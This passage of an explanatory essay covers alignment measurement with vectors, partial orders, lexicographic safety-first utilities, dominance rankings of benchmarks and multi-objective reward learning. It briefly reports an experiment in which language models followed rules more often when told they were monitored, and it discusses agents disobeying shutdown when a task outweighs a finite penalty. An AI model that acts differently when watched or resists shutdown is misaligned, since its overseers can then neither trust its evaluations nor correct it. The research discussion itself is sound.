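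Using several scores instead of one leaves these problems in place, since each score has errors and the list may still omit something. The distortions can also differ between values. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues with ten language models and 32 values, such as sympathy and autonomy. The models had to choose between following a rule and expressing one of the values. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring their answers, and the average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in the gaps came from the combination of model and value, though the rules' wording also differed between values. A developer who scored each value separately would therefore need to check each one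 for this effect.

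## Vectors and partial orders in place of a single score

A developer who scores several values separately gets a list of numbers, called a vector, for each system. Instead of adding the numbers up, the developer could publish the vectors and rank two systems only when their vectors can be ranked. This still counts as measurement in the representational sense, because relations among vectors can match relations among things, just as relations among single numbers can. Some relations among vectors leave some pairs unranked. For example, (3, 2) is at least as large as (1, 2) in every coordinate, but comparing (3, 2) with (1, 5) coordinate by coordinate gives no ranking, because each is larger in one coordinate.

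### Agreement among utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suspected in 1944 that utility theory could do without the completeness axiom. The 2002 draft of a paper on the subject quotes their remark that dropping it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they thought less satisfactory and did not develop.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory with a single utility function. As with Fishburn's one-way numbers, no one can recover a person's preferences from the theory's expected utilities. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, and fixed it with a stronger continuity assumption.

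Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recover the preferences in full by using a set of utility functions, U. A lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q exactly when

E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the average utility of p's outcomes according to u. If the functions disagree about two lotteries, the person doesn't rank them. For a finite list of outcomes, such a set exists if and only if the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity. The usual version requires break-even chances, which may not exist when preferences have gaps. The new one requires that if p₁ is at least as good as q₁, p₂ as q₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach p and q, then p is at least as good as q.

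For finitely many outcomes, the proof is mostly geometric. We write each lottery as a list of probabilities and take the difference p − q for every pair in which p is at least as good as q. Independence and continuity imply that the ranking of p and q depends only on the direction of p − q. Transitivity and independence imply that the sum of two such differences points in the direction of another. These directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. If the person can rank every pair of lotteries and isn't indifferent between all of them, the cone is a single half-space, so one utility function is enough.

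The table shows how two utility functions score the frank, kind and kinder replies. Both functions assign 1 to an ideal reply and 0 to a useless one.

| Reply | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Kind | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Kinder | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The kinder reply scores higher than the kind one on both u₁ and u₂, while the frank reply scores higher than either of them on u₁ but lower on u₂. These are the same comparisons as in the small-improvement argument, and a single number per reply could not represent them.

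The break-even chance becomes a range, which for the frank reply is 0.3 to 0.8. A gamble with a 0.2 chance of the ideal reply, and the useless reply otherwise, is worse than the frank reply on both functions, and a gamble with a 0.9 chance is better on both. Between 0.3 and 0.8, the gamble is better on one function and worse on the other, so the person doesn't rank it against the frank reply. But these ranges can't replace the two functions. The kind reply's range is 0.3 to 0.7 and the kinder reply's is 0.35 to 0.75, and because they overlap, the ranges alone don't show that the kinder reply is better.

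The theory gets harder with infinitely many outcomes. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) studies a weaker continuity condition, under which y must be at least as good as z if mixing even the smallest amount of x into y makes it better than z. This condition isn't always enough to guarantee that a set of utility functions exists to represent the preferences, but it is enough when the space of gambles has countably many dimensions. A language model's possible answers are countable, so this result covers gambles that each involve finitely many answers.

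### What the set leaves open

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues prove that the preferences determine only the closed convex cone that the functions generate together with all constants. So we can change each function's unit and zero separately, or add any weighted sum of the functions with nonnegative weights to the set, without changing the preferences it represents.

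This makes it meaningless to count how many functions favour an option. Suppose we add the average of u₁ and u₂, which gives the frank reply 0.55 and the kind one 0.50. Two of the three functions now favour frankness. If we instead add a sum that is 20% u₁ and 80% u₂, the frank reply gets 0.40 and the kind one 0.62, so two of the three favour kindness. Neither addition changes any of the person's preferences. If a developer reported that most of a person's utility functions favour frankness, that majority would only reflect how someone wrote down the set.

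The preferences determine the outermost functions, so any finite set that represents the same preferences as u₁ and u₂ must contain both, up to a change of unit and zero. But the theorem doesn't establish what these functions stand for. They could be honesty and kindness, two ways of weighing honesty against kindness, or the tastes of two people who must decide together.

### Safety first

Putting safety absolutely first violates continuity, but Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that vectors can still represent such preferences. If an ordering of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, each lottery can be assigned a vector of expected utilities, and comparing these vectors lexicographically gives the ordering. The vectors are finite when there are finitely many outcomes, but Nakamura notes that in general Hausner's axioms yield vectors with infinitely many coordinates.

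Hausner's theorem doesn't say how many coordinates a person needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, add an axiom that reduces the number to two. Their "Safety First" axiom singles out a disaster, d, and requires that for any safe lotteries p and q and any positive chance ε,

εd + (1 − ε)p is worse than q.

They assume continuity only among safe lotteries, so ordinary utilities u′ exist for those lotteries. A safe outcome x gets the vector (0, u′(x)), and the disaster gets (−1, 0).

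Suppose an excellent answer is worth 10 and a mediocre one 1. A gamble that carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and otherwise yields the excellent answer has the score (−0.000001, 9.99999). The mediocre answer has the score (0, 1) and ranks higher because its first coordinate is larger. When two gambles carry the same risk of disaster, the second coordinate determines which ranks higher.

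The first coordinate is measured on an interval scale. We can change the unit and zero of the second coordinate too, but we can also add any multiple of the first coordinate to it. For example, a risky plan at (−0.1, 4.5) appears more useful than a safe plan at (0, 4). If we add ten times the first coordinate to the second, the risky plan's second coordinate falls to 3.5 while the safe plan's stays at 4. Both versions represent the same preferences, so a lead in the second coordinate is meaningful only when the first coordinates are equal.

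For agents that act over many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an assumption of memorylessness and derive a formula for updating the vector one step at a time. Each step's reward is multiplied by the chance that no disaster follows, so a reward of 5 contributes 4.5 if the rest of the plan has a 10% risk of disaster. They also prove that, with suitable discounting, such an agent always has a best policy that isn't random and doesn't depend on where the agent starts. An agent that maximises benefit under a cap on expected harm may have no such policy.

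Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply lexicographic utilities to designing useful agents that let people shut them down. If disobeying a shutdown instruction carries only a finite penalty, a valuable enough task can outweigh that penalty. They propose giving the instruction strict priority over the task, so that no task is valuable enough to justify disobeying.

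Under strict priority, the second coordinate would hardly ever matter, because real estimates of risk almost never tie exactly. The agent would give up any amount of usefulness for a trivial gain in safety. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

The natural remedy of ignoring differences in risk below some threshold can produce cycles. Suppose three plans have disaster risks of 0, 6 and 12 in a million and usefulness of 1, 2 and 3, and we ignore differences in risk smaller than 10 in a million. The second plan then beats the first on usefulness, the third beats the second on usefulness, and the first beats the third on risk. People can fall into the same pattern when choosing between Tversky's gambles.

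McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that even without both completeness and continuity, transitivity and independence are enough for a representation that combines the two kinds of vector. One lottery is at least as good as another when it is at least as good on every lexicographic scale in a collection. Transitivity has to stay because neither way of comparing vectors can produce a cycle, so vectors cannot represent a majority's preferences when those preferences form a cycle.

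### Ranking systems by dominance

A set of utility functions for outcomes also gives a partial ordering of systems. One system is at least as well aligned as another if, under every function in the set, its expected loss is no larger. If the functions disagree about which system has the smaller expected loss, the principal's values do not rank the two systems.

Developers more often start with scores for separate qualities. Suppose three systems have these scores for honesty and harm-avoidance:

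- A: (0.9, 0.6)
- B: (0.7, 0.8)
- C: (0.6, 0.5)

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C. A is more honest than B but worse at avoiding harm, so dominance does not rank those two. These comparisons need only ordinal scales, because stretching either scale without changing its order leaves the results the same.

To rank A and B, we need to decide how much each scale counts. If honesty has weight w and harm-avoidance has weight 1 − w, A's total is 0.6 + 0.3w and B's is 0.8 − 0.1w, so A leads when w is more than one half.

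| Weight on honesty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Suppose a panel can't agree on an exact weight for honesty, but every member puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. A has the highest total at both ends of that range. The totals are linear in the weight, so A also has the highest total everywhere in between, and the panel can rank A first without settling on a weight. If the range were 0.4 to 0.8, the panel couldn't rank A and B against each other, but both would still rank above C.

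Ranges of weights and sets of utility functions are closely related. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes the trade-offs a person accepts as a cone, and the compatible utilities as the linear functions that never count an accepted trade-off as a loss. If the person accepts only changes that make nothing worse, these functions are the weighted sums without negative weights. Dominance therefore means agreement among all non-negative weights. Each further trade-off the person accepts rules out some weights and may allow more pairs of options to be ranked.

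In his 1970 paper *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Amartya Sen studied the same kind of ordering for the welfare of different people. If we can't compare one person's gains with another's at all, we can rank two policies only when one is at least as good for everybody. If we can compare them exactly, we can rank every pair of policies by adding up gains and losses. Sen studied the cases in between, where we know roughly how one person's unit of welfare compares with another's. The more precisely we know this, the more pairs we can rank.

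Weights are meaningful only relative to the units of the scores. If we halve all the honesty scores, A leads only when honesty has more than two thirds of the weight, and a panel whose honesty weights still start at 0.6 no longer agrees that A leads. It is safer to ask the panel directly whether 0.2 more honesty is worth 0.2 less harm-avoidance, and to show examples of replies at those levels.

### Benchmarks without averages

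Benchmarks add another difficulty, because each system has a vector of scores for every test set and the test sets are only a sample. Jansen and Nalenz (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, address this problem for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They object that the usual aggregates are cumbersome and often self-contradictory.

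Suppose two assistants take two equally important tests of honesty and caution.

| Assistant | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| D | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.9) |
| E | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.5) |

Neither D nor E dominates the other on either test. But each of D's results is better in both honesty and caution than E's result on the other test. If a result is worth the same whichever test it comes from, D has the higher average utility under every utility function that increases with honesty and caution, which means that D stochastically dominates E. Averaging the scores would also put D first, but those averages are justified only if the scores are on an interval scale.

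The generalised version can use extra information, such as a judgement that one improvement matters more than another, without requiring a full set of weights. A linear program searches for the compatible utility function least favourable to D. If even that function doesn't put E ahead, D dominates. Jansen and Nalenz then test whether the dominance could be due to the random choice of test sets by reshuffling the results between D and E. The approach seems well suited to alignment benchmarks, where grades are often ordinal and the choice of test situations is somewhat arbitrary.

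### What vectors cost

Dominance ranks fewer and fewer pairs as the list of dimensions grows. If there are k independent dimensions and no ties, each is equally likely to favour either of two systems. The chance that they all favour the same one is

2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1−k).

If the dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other is 1 in 2 for two dimensions and 1 in 16 for five. For 32 dimensions, the number of values in the monitoring experiment by Ray and colleagues, it is about 1 in 2 billion. Dominance also rules out few candidates. Among 20 systems with five independent dimensions, about 14 on average would not be dominated by any other.

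Real dimensions are rarely independent, and positive correlations between them make it more likely that one system dominates the other. If the differences between two systems follow a normal distribution and every pair of the five dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of dominance rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 3. But if the correlations come from general capability, many of the extra rankings will partly reflect competence.

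Each coordinate also has to be measurable on its own. An honesty score still depends on the graders' standard and is open to Goodhart effects, and graders may be unable to compare an invented citation with a misleading omission. Splitting honesty into several scores may help with the last problem, but it adds dimensions.

The choice of dimensions affects which systems dominate others. Adding a dimension can remove a dominance relation, but it can't reverse one. If C's developer adds a score for brevity and C is the briefest of the three systems, neither A nor B dominates C any longer. A developer whose system does badly can therefore nearly always find a dimension that keeps it from being dominated. This gives readers a reason to prefer a list of dimensions fixed before the results came in.

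A developer who can release only one system may still have to choose between A and B. If all the weights are positive, no other system dominates the one with the highest weighted sum, so the sum is a reasonable tie-breaker. The developer should then report that A dominates C and that A was chosen over B by weighted sum, because only the second result depends on the weights.

### Is a single reward enough?

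Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about whether a reward should be a single number or a vector. Silver and colleagues claimed in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that single rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical, and that developing and aligning a general artificial intelligence requires rewards with several dimensions.

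The two claims are partly about different things, since a single reward might be enough to produce a very capable agent and still be a poor record of what people want the agent to do. Those who favour a single reward can point out that the agent must eventually choose an action, and that preferences satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can be represented by a single utility function. Their opponents can reply that completeness and continuity are the axioms people have most reason to doubt, and that a single number hides the trade-offs made in constructing it.

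Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose the disaster risks of any two available plans are either equal or at least 1 in 1,000 apart, and the plans' usefulness never differs by more than 10. A penalty of 10,001 for disaster then reproduces every safety-first choice. But if a new plan cuts the risk by one in a million and is slightly less useful, the same penalty can lead to the wrong choice. The vector therefore describes the person's values better, even where a single reward produces the same choices.

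In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) report that Miura (2023) proved that vector rewards can't express every task either. Miura treats a task as a set of acceptable policies. A vector reward expresses the task if the acceptable policies are exactly those whose expected reward reaches a given minimum on each dimension.

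A simple case shows how this can fail. Suppose an assistant may use British or American spelling but mustn't mix them, and it picks British spelling for each word with a fixed probability p. The expected reward on any dimension is linear in p, so if all-American and all-British spelling both reach the minimum, choosing at random for each word does too. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to each. Adding the spelling used so far to the description of the situation would solve this case, as a similar addition did for the promised book.

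Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. In the most general one that uses several rewards, a designer can rank the vectors of expected rewards in any complete order, including lexicographic orders that no single number per policy can represent. But a designer who assigns numbers directly to policies can distinguish two policies that differ only in what they would do in an emergency that never happens. Reward vectors can't distinguish them, because both policies have the same expected rewards on every dimension.

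Vectors can also get very long. To distinguish every pair of policies that behave differently in practice, the designer may need a separate reward for each combination of situation, action and next situation, which comes to 400 rewards for ten situations and four actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods efficiently in general.

### Learning a vector from comparisons

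If representing people's values requires a vector, developers would like to learn it from preference data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model so that raters can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable.

Let δ be the list of differences between two options, one for each value. The model computes a score for each answer:

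- First is better: half the sum of the differences.
- Second is better: minus half the sum.
- Equal: a constant, α.
- Incomparable: γ√k × (standard deviation of the differences) + β, where k is the number of values.

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose the two values are honesty and kindness, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If one reply is ahead by 2 on both, the differences have a standard deviation of zero, and the rater prefers that reply about 73% of the time. If it is ahead by 2 on honesty and behind by 2 on kindness, the differences sum to zero and have a standard deviation of 2, and the rater answers "incomparable" about 82% of the time.

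Drago and colleagues prove how much of the vector such answers can reveal, given a sufficiently varied set of comparisons. The data determine differences in the sum of the coordinates, but determine the conflict between the coordinates only up to scale. With two values, the only other uncertainty is which coordinate is which, and someone could settle that by looking at a few replies. With three or more, infinitely many vectors fit the data equally well. For instance, differences of 2, −1 and −1 for honesty, kindness and brevity produce the same four probabilities as differences of about 1.73, −1.73 and 0, because the sum and the standard deviation are the same.

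The method therefore recovers a single number, the unweighted total, most securely. This is partly because the model uses only the sum and the standard deviation, and a different model might recover more. Other obstacles are more general. Drago and colleagues show that no model that behaves sensibly in clear cases leads to a convex training problem, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. They also assume that the developer knows the number of values, since finding the smallest number of coordinates that fits a partial order is computationally intractable in general. Their only experiment is an illustration in a simple grid world.

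Asking about each value separately avoids much of the ambiguity. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model on each teacher's preferences, so it is always clear whose judgements a coordinate represents. The teachers might be experts on different aspects of a task. In simulated control tasks, including a robot arm closing a drawer, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested. It produces a set of policies with different trade-offs between the teachers, and each stakeholder picks the one they prefer. Stakeholders who share one assistant would still need to agree on a policy.
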